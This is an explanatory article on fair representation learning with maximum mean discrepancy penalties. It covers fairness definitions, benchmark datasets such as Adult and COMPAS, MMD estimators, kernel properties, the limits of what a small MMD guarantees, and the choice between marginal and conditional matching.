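# Learning representations that hide a protected attribute with maximum mean discrepancy penalties, and what this costs in accuracy

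## What it means for a representation to hide a protected attribute

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that turns records about people into vectors of numbers. The vectors keep the information needed for a prediction and leave out a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that they should not reveal. One method adds a penalty during training that grows as the distributions of the vectors for two groups, such as men and women, become more different. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions.

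A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay might delete the column for sex before training its model, but keep occupation and weekly working hours because both help to predict repayment. Both also help to predict sex. In Adult, a dataset of US census records from 1994, men outnumber women about two to one. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ratio is about seven to one among people who work more than 40 hours a week, so guessing that anyone in that group is a man would be right about seven times in eight. The dataset also has a relationship column whose values include husband and wife, which reveals the sex of many married people. Ordinary training doesn't stop a model from combining such columns into a proxy for sex whenever sex helps to predict the label.

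Columns that carry this kind of information are proxies. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring the protected attribute, because it can so often be predicted from other features. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar American example of ZIP code and ethnicity. Deleting the proxies as well rarely solves the problem. Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every correlated feature could drastically reduce the data's usefulness. In the lender's case, deleting working hours would remove information about income as well as sex.

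The alternative is to keep the columns and constrain what the model computes from them. For this purpose the model has two parts. The encoder, f, turns the input X into a vector Z = f(X), the representation. The prediction head, h, then computes a prediction Ŷ = h(Z) of the label Y from that vector alone. Training adjusts both parts to make one number small, the prediction error plus λ times a penalty:

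loss = error(h(Z), Y) + λ · D(Z among people with A = 0, Z among people with A = 1)

A is the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, and D measures how far apart the distributions of the two groups' representations are. D is zero when the distributions are the same. The penalty weight λ controls the trade-off between predictive detail and a small D. Training is ordinary at λ = 0, and as λ grows, the encoder discards more predictive detail to bring the groups together. Training requires A to sort people into groups, but the finished model takes only X as input. Some papers, including that of Cerrato and colleagues, use two weights that add up to one. If the penalty's weight is w, then λ = w/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 means λ = 1 and w = 0.9 means λ = 9.

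### Three definitions of a fair prediction

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves the applicant.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

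Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equal opportunity keeps half of that condition, usually the half for the favourable label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The table gives the number of people whom the lender approves under four invented rules.

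| What the rule satisfies | Men who would repay (60) | Men who would default (40) | Women who would repay (40) | Women who would default (60) | All men / all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 / 50 |
| Equalized odds | 45 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 55 / 45 |
| Equal opportunity only | 45 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 65 / 36 |
| Perfect prediction | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 / 40 |

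Under the equalized-odds rule, the lender approves 75% of applicants who would repay and 25% of those who would default, regardless of sex. Under the equal-opportunity rule, it still approves 75% of the men and women who would repay, but it approves 50% of the men who would default and 10% of the women who would default.

In practice, researchers report how far a model is from meeting each condition as the gap between the condition's two sides. Equalized odds has two gaps, one for each label, and papers combine them differently. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses the larger gap, while Le Quy and colleagues add the two. The demographic-parity rule in the table misses equalized odds by 0.17 on the first measure and 0.33 on the second, so figures from different papers should be compared only after checking which measure each paper uses.

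Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict whenever base rates differ. Under equalized odds, the lender approves the same share t of those who would repay and the same share u of those who would default in each group. A group with base rate b then has an approval rate of t·b + u·(1 − b), so the two groups' approval rates differ by (t − u) times the difference in base rates. In the table, this is (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.20 = 0.10, the difference between approval rates of 55% and 45%. The difference vanishes only if the base rates match or if t = u, which means the lender approves applicants who would repay no more often than those who would default.

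Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages agree, and this can happen without malice where one group has little training data. It also rules out the perfect predictor, as the last row of the table shows. Both objections rest on treating Y as the truth. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that the label is often a biased measurement. For example, a model meant to predict crime learns from arrests, and the police do not watch all neighbourhoods equally. Equalized odds inherits such a bias in full, because it conditions on the recorded label. The case for demographic parity is therefore strongest where the label is least reliable, and weak where the label records something like actual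 repayment. Both definitions constrain only group averages, so they guarantee little to any individual applicant.

### Why hiding A in the representation is enough

If Z is independent of A, every prediction that a head computes from Z alone satisfies demographic parity. The proof takes two lines:

Independence means P(Z ∈ B | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ B | A = 1) for every set B of possible representations.

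A representation Z hides a binary protected attribute A if Z has the same distribution when A = 0 as when A = 1. Any classifier h that uses only Z then makes positive predictions at the same rate in both groups. To see this, let Ŷ = h(Z) and let B be the set of all z with h(z) = 1. Z is equally likely to fall in B in either group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The argument holds for any head h, including a linear rule, a deep network or a head that someone trains years later for another label, as long as h doesn't also take X or A as input. If the groups' representations match only approximately, so that the probability of every set B differs between the groups by at most 0.05, no head can have a demographic parity gap above 0.05. The same argument applies within each label. Zhao and colleagues show that if the groups' representations match among people with Y = 1 and also among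 people with Y = 0, every head satisfies equalized odds.

The converse fails. A head can satisfy demographic parity while Z reveals A completely, for instance by approving everyone.

Making Z independent of A can also remove information about Y. In *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025) consider two requirements, that Z keep all the information X contains about Y and that Z be independent of A. They argue that no representation can meet both when Y and A are related, because some of the information about Y is also information about A.

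### Fair decisions and shareable representations

People use these methods for one of two goals, and Cerrato and colleagues argue that researchers should test for both. The first is fair decisions from a single model. In this case, the lender trains the encoder and head together, uses that head to make decisions, checks the gaps in its approvals, and keeps Z inside the company.

The other goal is a representation that is safe to share. A trusted party, perhaps a regulator, has access to X and A, trains the encoder, and passes only Z to companies that then train their own models. This is attractive because the companies need no fairness expertise and never hold the sensitive data. Chouldechova and Roth write that others may, in principle, use such data without risk of disparate outcomes, but that recipients may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than those the trusted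 party used to remove it.

The shareable representation is a much harder goal. If Z consists of ten numbers, one of which records sex exactly, and the lender's own head gives that number a weight of zero, the approvals may well satisfy demographic parity. But any company that receives Z can still read off each applicant's sex and build a model that discriminates by it. Cerrato and colleagues describe another way decisions can look fair while Z still reveals A. When Y and A are correlated, a weak head will look reasonably fair simply because it predicts little. Fair decisions are therefore poor evidence that Z hides A. The direct test is a probe, a separate classifier that an auditor trains afterwards to predict A from Z. If the probe beats guessing, Z still contains information about A, which is called leakage.

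Someone who wants only fair decisions may not need a representation method. Cerrato and colleagues note that if the lender may use A when making a decision, adjusting the outputs of a trained model is provably optimal. They add that learned representations are hard to interpret, which counts against them in high-stakes uses, and conclude that the main reason to use these methods is to get a representation that can be shared. That seems slightly too strong, because many organisations are in the setting Zhao and colleagues study, where A is available for training but not afterwards, so outputs can't be adjusted by group.

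### Origins

The idea dates from 2013, when Richard Zemel and colleagues published *Learning Fair Representations*. Their method assigned each person, with some randomness, to one of a set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data. It chose the prototypes and assignments to treat the groups equally, lose little information about X, and predict Y accurately.

Neural networks became the dominant method from about 2015, with two main approaches. In adversarial training, which Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey applied to the problem, a second network learns to predict A from Z while the encoder learns to make those predictions wrong. Zhou and colleagues object that maximising a classifier's error is not the same as removing information. If a classifier always gets a two-valued attribute wrong, flipping its answers recovers the attribute. The other approach compares the two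 groups' distributions directly, without a second network. The Variational Fair Autoencoder of Christos Louizos and colleagues did this with the MMD, and later work used other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance.

### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from a few public datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that Adult and German credit were still the most used in the literature.

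| Dataset | Records | Label (Y = 1) | Usual attribute A | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 in 1994 | Sex | Men 31.0%, women 11.3% |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Rearrest within two years | Race | Black defendants 52.9%, others 40.0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good credit risk | Sex | Men 72.3%, women 64.8% |
| Heritage Health | Varies by version | Hospital stay, or illness score above zero | Age | Varies by version |
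| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 in 2018 | Sex or race | 36.9% overall |

The sizes of Adult, COMPAS and German credit come from Le Quy and colleagues, as do the base rates for German credit. The base rates for Adult and COMPAS come from Zhao and colleagues, who dropped incomplete records. COMPAS holds data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after the risk-scoring software the court system used on them. Zhao and colleagues label their COMPAS comparison group white, but it makes up 48.6% of the defendants, and Le Quy and colleagues count only 34% as white. The group must therefore include everyone who is not black.

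The German credit dataset is too small for fine comparisons. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that researchers commonly hold back 20% to 30% of a dataset for testing. Thirty per cent of German credit is 300 people, of whom about 93 are women. If a model approves around 70% of applicants, the measured gap in approval rates between men and women has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so a gap of three or four points may be due to chance.

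Heritage Health began as a prediction contest on insurance records. The name now covers several datasets, so accuracy figures on "Health" from different papers are often not comparable. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes 147,473 patients and the task of predicting whether a person will spend any days in hospital in the following year. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) uses 66,813 examples, splits people at age 70, and predicts whether the Charlson index, a score of accompanying illnesses, is above zero. *FARE* (2022) has 218,415 examples.

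Adult has a subtler defect in its income threshold of $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that this was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but the 89th among women. A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women, but predicting "below $50,000" for every woman is already almost 89% accurate. When they rebuilt the data with exact incomes and moved the threshold, demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A small loss of accuracy on Adult is therefore weak evidence that a method preserves accuracy in general.

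Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome as the replacement, using a much larger census survey. It has ten features and separate versions for each state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The choice of version also matters, because the same fairness methods had very different effects on accuracy and on the demographic parity gap from state to state.

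## Measuring how far apart two groups are

The penalty in the training loss needs a distance D between the two groups' representations that can be estimated from a limited number of people. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2007) developed the MMD in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* to test whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution. A fuller account, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), gives the example of two laboratories that have measured the same type of tissue and want to know whether they can analyse their data together. Statisticians use the MMD to detect a difference between two groups, whereas fair representation learning trains an encoder to make the MMD small.

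### From two averages to a kernel

The simplest way to compare two groups is to measure the distance between their average representations, but this misses any difference that leaves the averages equal. Suppose Z is a single number, half of the men are at −1 and half at 1, and all of the women are at 0. Both averages are 0, so the distance is 0, but a head that approves everyone above 0.5 approves half of the men and none of the women.

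A second average exposes the difference. The mean of z² is 1 for the men and 0 for the women. So the next step is to replace each z with a list of features, here ψ(z) = (z, z²), and to average the whole list in each group. If m₀ and m₁ are the average lists for groups 0 and 1, the squared MMD is the squared distance between them:

MMD² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖²

Longer lists can expose more kinds of difference, but they also take longer to compute. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, show the way around this. Expanding the square gives

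MMD² = m₀·m₀ + m₁·m₁ − 2 m₀·m₁

The dot product of two averages equals the average of the dot products, so m₀·m₀ is the mean of ψ(z)·ψ(z′) over all pairs z and z′ from group 0. The features therefore matter only through the dot products of pairs. The function k(z, z′) = ψ(z)·ψ(z′) is the kernel, and it scores how similar two points are. In terms of the kernel, the formula has three parts:

MMD² = (mean of k within group 0) + (mean of k within group 1) − 2 × (mean of k between the groups)

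If the groups have the same distribution, the three means are equal and the formula gives zero. If people resemble their own group more than the other group, it gives a positive number.

Nobody has to write down the features to use this formula, so the list can even be infinitely long. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the bandwidth. Two identical points score 1, points one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart score 0.01. When Z is a single number, a power-series expansion of this kernel gives its features:

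ψⱼ(z) = exp(−z²/2σ²) · (z/σ)ʲ / √(j!), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

A moment is the average of a power of z. Because the list includes every power of z, Louizos and colleagues can describe minimising the MMD as matching all the moments of the two distributions. But dividing by √(j!) shrinks the features with high powers, so a mismatch that appears only in those features adds very little to the MMD.

### A worked example and two estimators

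In a small example, group 0 has two people with representations 0 and 1, and group 1 has two people with representations 1 and 2. A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives a similarity of 1 at distance 0, 0.6065 at distance 1 and 0.1353 at distance 2.

| Comparison | Similarities of the four pairs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Within group 0 | 1, 0.6065, 0.6065, 1 | 0.8033 |
| Within group 1 | 1, 0.6065, 0.6065, 1 | 0.8033 |
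| Between the groups | 0.6065, 0.1353, 1, 0.6065 | 0.5871 |

The squared MMD is 0.8033 + 0.8033 − 2 × 0.5871 = 0.432, and the MMD is its square root, 0.66.

Each within-group row includes two pairs that compare a person with themselves, and these pairs always score 1. Without them, the mean similarity within each group is 0.6065, and the squared MMD falls from 0.432 to 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.5871 = 0.039.

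The two figures answer different questions. If these four people are everyone there is, 0.432 is exactly right. If they are a sample from two larger groups, 0.432 is too high on average, because a self-comparison says nothing about how similar two different members of the group are. Statisticians call the version with self-comparisons the biased estimator. For n₀ people in group 0 and n₁ in group 1, it is

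(1/n₀²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/n₁²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − (2/n₀n₁) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

where z runs over group 0 and z′ over group 1. The unbiased estimator leaves out the terms with i = j in the first two sums and divides those sums by n₀(n₀ − 1) and n₁(n₁ − 1). Over many samples, its average equals the squared MMD of the full groups.

The two estimators differ by (1 − a₀)/n₀ + (1 − a₁)/n₁, where a₀ and a₁ are the mean similarities between different members of each group. In the example, the difference is 0.3935/2 + 0.3935/2, or about 0.39. With 1,000 people in each group and the same similarities, it would be about 0.0008, so the choice of estimator matters mainly for small samples, such as the batches used to compute the penalty during training. The biased estimator's extra term shrinks as a₀ and a₁ rise, so training with it slightly favors encoders that place each group's members closer together,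 whether or not the two groups match.

The unbiased estimator can be negative. If both groups had people at 0 and 1, the biased estimator would give exactly 0 and the unbiased one −0.39. When the two full groups have the same distribution, the true value is zero, and estimates that vary from sample to sample can average zero only if some are negative. The biased estimator is never negative, so it is too high on average when the distributions are the same. For a kernel whose largest value is 1 and n people in each group, Gretton and colleagues bound this upward bias in the MMD by √(2/n), which is 0.14 for n = 100. An MMD of 0.1 on such a sample may therefore reflect no real difference.

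Some papers use a third version when the groups are the same size. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) pair each member of one group with a member of the other and leave out the similarity within each pair. This version is also unbiased, but its value depends on the pairing. In the example, pairing 0 with 1 and 1 with 2 gives 0.078, while pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 1 gives 0, for an average of 0.039. Deka and Sutherland call the difference between the versions usually trivial in practice, which is reasonable for samples of ordinary size. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the version without pairing, which also works for groups of unequal size and varies least from sample to sample among unbiased estimators.

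### When zero means that the distributions are equal

How much we can conclude from an MMD of zero depends on the kernel. The table below gives the squared MMD for three pairs of groups and three kernels, treating each group as a complete population.

| Group 0 | Group 1 | Linear kernel, z·z′ | Quadratic kernel, (1 + z·z′)² | Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | Half at 1, half at 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.432 |
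| Half at −1, half at 1 | All at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.355 |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1/8 at −2, 3/4 at 0, 1/8 at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.148 |

In *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) show that the linear kernel's MMD is the distance between the groups' means, because its only feature is z itself, and that the quadratic kernel compares means and covariances. In the last row, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so the quadratic kernel gives an MMD of zero. But a head that approves everyone above 0.5 still approves half of group 0 and an eighth of group 1.

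A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, as is the Laplacian kernel, which decays with distance as exp(−|z − z′|/σ). The reason becomes clearer when we write the MMD in terms of waves. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two points, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the squared MMD is a weighted sum, over all frequencies ω, of

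(difference between the groups in the mean of cos ωZ)² + (difference between the groups in the mean of sin ωZ)²

For the Gaussian kernel, the weights form a bell curve centred on ω = 0 with standard deviation 1/σ. Because this curve is positive everywhere, the sum is zero only if the two groups have the same mean cosine and the same mean sine at every frequency. By a standard theorem of probability, their distributions are then equal. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a bounded, continuous kernel of this type is characteristic exactly when every range of frequencies has some weight. The sinc kernel, sin(c(z − z′))/(z − z′), fails this condition because it gives no weight to frequencies above c, so two groups that differ only above c have an MMD of zero.

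With a characteristic kernel, an MMD of zero means that Z is independent of A, so every head that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity. With a linear kernel, an MMD of zero means only that any score linear in Z has the same average in both groups. Approval rates can still differ, because a lender compares the score with a cutoff and the two groups' scores may be spread differently around it.

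The discussion so far concerns an MMD of exactly zero between the full groups. Training makes the MMD between samples small, which is a weaker condition, so users need to know what a small value guarantees.

### What a small MMD guarantees

A kernel comes with a set of functions, namely all the weighted sums of its features:

f(z) = w·ψ(z)

Mathematicians call this set the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm of f, written ‖f‖, is the length of the shortest list of weights w that produces f. A function with a small norm is smooth, because a function needs large weights to rise and fall sharply within a short distance.

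The guarantee is that for every f in this set, the difference between the groups in the average of f is at most ‖f‖ × MMD. The derivation is short. The average of f in group 0 is w·m₀, because averaging a weighted sum of features is the same as taking the weighted sum of their averages. Likewise, the average in group 1 is w·m₁. So

|mean of f in group 0 − mean of f in group 1| = |w·(m₀ − m₁)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖m₀ − m₁‖ = ‖f‖ · MMD

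By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. If a head's scoring function has a norm of 5 and the MMD between the groups is 0.01, the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.05.

The inequality becomes an equality when w points in the same direction as m₀ − m₁, so no smaller bound would hold for every f. The MMD is therefore the maximum discrepancy between two means over all functions with a norm of at most 1, which explains its name. Gretton and colleagues define it this way and call the function that attains the maximum the witness function. Up to scaling, its value at a point t is the mean similarity of t to group 0 minus its mean similarity to group 1.

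In the worked example, the terms for the two people at 1 cancel, so the witness function is (k(0, t) − k(2, t))/2. It equals 0.432 at t = 0, zero at t = 1 and −0.432 at t = 2. Its average is 0.216 in group 0 and −0.216 in group 1, a difference of 0.432. Its norm equals the MMD, about 0.66, and the unrounded product of the two is also 0.432, consistent with the bound. Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function is negative in the centre and the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. A developer could draw the same plot for a representation with one or two dimensions to see where the groups still differ.

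### Decisions that the guarantee does not cover

A lender's yes/no decision is a step function f(z), which is 0 below a cutoff and 1 above it. The Gaussian kernel's set of functions doesn't include steps. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) proves that every function in the set is real analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near each point. A real analytic function that is constant on some interval is constant everywhere, so it can't stay at 0 up to a cutoff and then jump to 1. The kernel's norm is therefore undefined for the step, so the bound doesn't limit the difference in approval rates.

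The set also lacks many smooth functions. It contains no polynomials other than zero, which excludes even a straight-line score. This was already known for the Gaussian kernel, and *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends it to a larger class of kernels. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, shows that the Gaussian kernel's set contains a bell-shaped function only if the function's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 bandwidths. The guarantee therefore does not cover a head that favours people in a narrower range, however smooth the head is.

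Approximation handles some of these cases. If a function g in the set stays within ε of f everywhere, the averages of f differ between the groups by at most ‖g‖ × MMD + 2ε. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use an inequality of this form in one of their proofs. It covers a straight-line score over a limited range, although reducing ε usually requires a g with a larger norm. It doesn't cover a step, because the step jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff while g is continuous and has nearly the same value on both sides. So ε is at least 0.5, and the bound allows the approval rates to differ by 1, which is the most they can ever differ. The bound is informative for a step only if hardly anyone lies near the cutoff, because g then needs to be close to the step only where there are people.

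The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of representations. It limits yes/no decisions, because no head's demographic parity gap can exceed it. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the MMD is at most a constant times the total variation distance. For the Gaussian kernel, the constant is 2 when total variation is measured from 0 to 1. A small total variation distance therefore forces the MMD to be small, but the total variation distance can be large even when the MMD is small.

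An encoder can lower the MMD by rescaling its representations, without making the groups harder to tell apart. If it multiplies all four representations in the worked example by 0.1, the groups lie at {0, 0.1} and {0.1, 0.2}. With the bandwidth still at 1, the MMD falls from 0.66 to 0.10. But the total variation distance stays at 0.5, and any head can undo the change by multiplying by 10. Setting the bandwidth relative to the spread of the representations prevents this particular failure.

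A finer pattern causes a failure that rescaling the bandwidth to the overall spread does not prevent. Suppose the members of group 0 are spread evenly over the 50 points 0, 0.2, 0.4, …, 9.8, and the members of group 1 over the 50 points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, …, 9.9. The groups share no point, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A classifier that multiplies z by 10 and checks whether the result is even or odd identifies everyone's group without error. If a lender approved the even numbers, it would approve all of group 0 and none of group 1. The MMD depends on the bandwidth:

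| Bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel | MMD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.171 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 |

At a bandwidth of 1, the MMD is only about 0.014. The bound still holds, since it implies only that any function in the kernel's set that equals 1 on group 0 and 0 on group 1 has a norm of at least 1/0.014, or about 70. Even at the narrowest bandwidth, the MMD is 0.2, far below the Gaussian kernel's upper limit of √2 (about 1.41), because each group is spread over 50 separate places. So dividing an MMD by its upper limit doesn't show how close the groups are to complete separation.

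The Gaussian kernel acts like a blur. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the MMD is proportional to a distance between the two groups' densities after adding random noise to every point. For a Gaussian kernel, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.71 bandwidths. With a bandwidth of 1, this noise wipes out a pattern whose points are 0.1 apart. The same blurring appears in the kernel's frequency weights. Relative to the slowest waves, a Gaussian kernel gives a weight of 0.45 to a wave that repeats every five bandwidths, but only about three billionths to one that repeats every bandwidth. The Laplacian kernel's weights fall much more slowly, and it still gives the latter wave a weight of 0.025. Both kernels are characteristic, so we can infer little from that property alone about how well a kernel detects fine differences.

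The failure also occurs when people are spread smoothly rather than placed at isolated points. Sriperumbudur and colleagues start with a uniform or normal density, add a sine-wave ripple to make a second density, and estimate the squared MMD from 1,000 draws from each, averaging over 100 repetitions. As the ripple becomes finer, the estimate decays towards zero, even though the groups become no harder to separate in principle. If the ripple's height is half that of the density, a classifier that approves people only where the ripple is above zero has a demographic parity gap of about 0.16, however fine the ripple is. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the kernel, the MMD between two different distributions can be arbitrarily small.

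### Why researchers accept a weaker distance

Total variation limits yes/no decisions, but it is hard to estimate from samples, which is a reason to penalise MMD instead. Two samples from the same continuous distribution almost never share a point, so the total variation distance between the samples is 1 even when the true distance is 0. By contrast, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the error in an MMD estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size for any pair of distributions. With kernels such as the Gaussian, this rate doesn't depend on how many numbers Z contains.

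The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the members of one group would have to move to match the other, lies between the two in some respects. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) use it as the penalty in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*. Like the MMD, it limits how much the average of a function f can differ between the groups, but the limit is the distance times the steepest slope of f, instead of the distance times its norm. On the interleaved grid this is more informative than the MMD at a wide bandwidth. The distance is 0.1, because each member of group 0 has to move by 0.1, and a function that climbs from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points has a slope of 10. The bound is therefore 10 × 0.1 = 1, which correctly allows a function that steep to separate the groups completely. But estimates of the distance converge slowly when Z contains many numbers. Like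 the MMD's, the guarantee also doesn't cover approval decisions, because a step is infinitely steep. Feng and colleagues write that their approach automatically ensures that no classifier can predict the protected attribute better than random guessing, but this is true only if the distance is exactly zero.

With a fixed number of people to study, no other statistic would remove the problem entirely. Gretton and colleagues show how to construct two different distributions that no test can reliably tell apart from samples of size m. They take any distribution, draw m² points from it, and define a second distribution that gives each of those points equal probability. For m = 100, the second distribution has 10,000 points, and a sample of 100 from it has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats. A sample without repeats is indistinguishable from a sample of 100 from the original. Yet if the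 original is continuous, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1.

Such cases may rarely matter in natural data, since there is no reason for two kinds of tissue to form an interleaved grid. But training an encoder favors any arrangement that keeps both the prediction error and the penalty low, and a fine pattern can do both when A helps to predict Y. Deka and Sutherland warn that a representation could hide information at a scale very different from the one that a single Gaussian kernel detects. They use a range of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths instead, and find that this produces a fairer result than one kernel does. A pattern much finer than the narrowest bandwidth would still add almost nothing to the penalty, so a low MMD cannot replace a probe.

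## Choosing which distributions to match

The MMD compares any two samples of vectors, so a developer must choose which vectors to compare and which people to put in each sample. These choices determine what protection a small penalty indicates and which information about Y the encoder loses.

### The representation or only the predictions

The penalty can compare either the groups' representations Z or their scores h(Z), which are single numbers such as the predicted probability of repayment. Matching Z protects more, because if Z is independent of A, so is every score that any head computes from it. Matching the scores protects only the decisions of the head being trained, because Z may still encode each applicant's sex in a component that this head ignores but another could use. With a characteristic kernel, an MMD of zero between men's and women's scores means that the same share of each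 group scores above any cutoff, so the lender can later move its cutoff without creating a gap in approval rates.

With exact matching and a flexible encoder, the stricter condition doesn't reduce accuracy any further. Suppose some score is independent of A and predicts Y well. The encoder can output that score as its entire representation Z, which is then independent of A and predicts Y just as well. But this Z is less useful for other tasks. For example, a company that wants to predict insurance claims can learn little from a repayment score.

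A lender that keeps the representation Z in-house can apply the penalty to the scores, as Google's MinDiff method does. Scores are also easy to inspect, because a developer can plot a histogram for each group and see where they differ. A regulator that distributes Z to other companies has to apply the penalty to Z itself.

### Whole groups or people with the same label

Marginal matching compares the groups as wholes, and conditional matching compares them separately within each label:

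marginal penalty = MMD(Z given A = 0, Z given A = 1)

conditional penalty = MMD(Z given A = 0 and Y = 0, Z given A = 1 and Y = 0) + MMD(Z given A = 0 and Y = 1, Z given A = 1 and Y = 1)

With a characteristic kernel, a marginal penalty of zero gives demographic parity for every classifier head, and a conditional penalty of zero gives equalized odds. A developer who wants only equal opportunity can keep the Y = 1 term and drop the Y = 0 term.

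The two penalties conflict when base rates differ, and the kernel's features show by how much. Suppose the conditional penalty is zero. Let p be the average feature list of people with Y = 1 and q that of people with Y = 0, which are now the same in both groups. A group with base rate b has the average b·p + (1 − b)·q, so the averages of the two groups differ by (b₀ − b₁)(p − q). Taking lengths gives

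marginal penalty = |b₀ − b₁| × MMD(Z given Y = 1, Z given Y = 0)

The last factor measures how well Z separates the labels. In the lending example, where 60% of men and 40% of women would repay, let Z be a single number equal to Y. The conditional penalty is zero. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the last factor is 0.887, so the marginal penalty is 0.2 × 0.887 = 0.177. Training can reduce the marginal penalty only by moving repayers and defaulters closer together or by giving men and women with the same label different values of Z. Either change makes Z worse at predicting repayment.

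Conditional matching keeps that information, but it doesn't hide A. Someone who sees Z in this example and guesses "man" for 1 and "woman" for 0 is right about 120 of the 200 applicants, or 60%, compared with 50% for guessing without Z. A probe that beats guessing therefore doesn't show that conditional matching has failed, and an auditor should run the probe separately among repayers and among defaulters. For the same reason, conditional matching doesn't suit a regulator who wants to keep recipients from learning A.

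Conditional matching also needs more data, because it splits each training batch into four groups. In the Adult dataset, a batch of 100 people contains about 33 women, of whom only about four earn more than $50,000. One of the penalty's two terms depends on those four women.

### How the association between A and Y arose

People usually choose between demographic parity and equalized odds on moral or legal grounds. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive the choice from the causes behind the data. They start from a condition on individuals that they call counterfactual invariance. Let X(a) be the features a person would have had if their attribute had been a. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

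f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

For a protected attribute, this is the same as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to the other group. No dataset contains the same person with both values of A, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask which statistical independence the condition implies, because a penalty can enforce independence.

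Which distributions to match depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. The text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful, so a model that predicts votes from text predicts an effect from its cause. A film reviewer's star rating shapes the text of the review, so a model that predicts stars from text predicts a cause from its effect. Predicting loan default resembles the first case, since an applicant's debts help to cause default, and medical diagnosis resembles the second, since a disease causes its symptoms.

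The source of the association between A and Y also matters. Under confounding, A and Y share a hidden cause. For example, if book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers, books may get both warmer reviews and more helpful votes. Under selection, the association comes from how people or items entered the dataset. For example, genre and rating will be associated in a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews if most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do.

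| Causal direction | Source of the association | What invariance implies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of A within each label | Conditional |
| Features cause label | Confounding, no selection | f(X) independent of A | Marginal |
| Features cause label | Selection, no confounding | f(X) independent of A within each label | Conditional |

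The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that the features A influences don't help predict Y once A and the other features are known.

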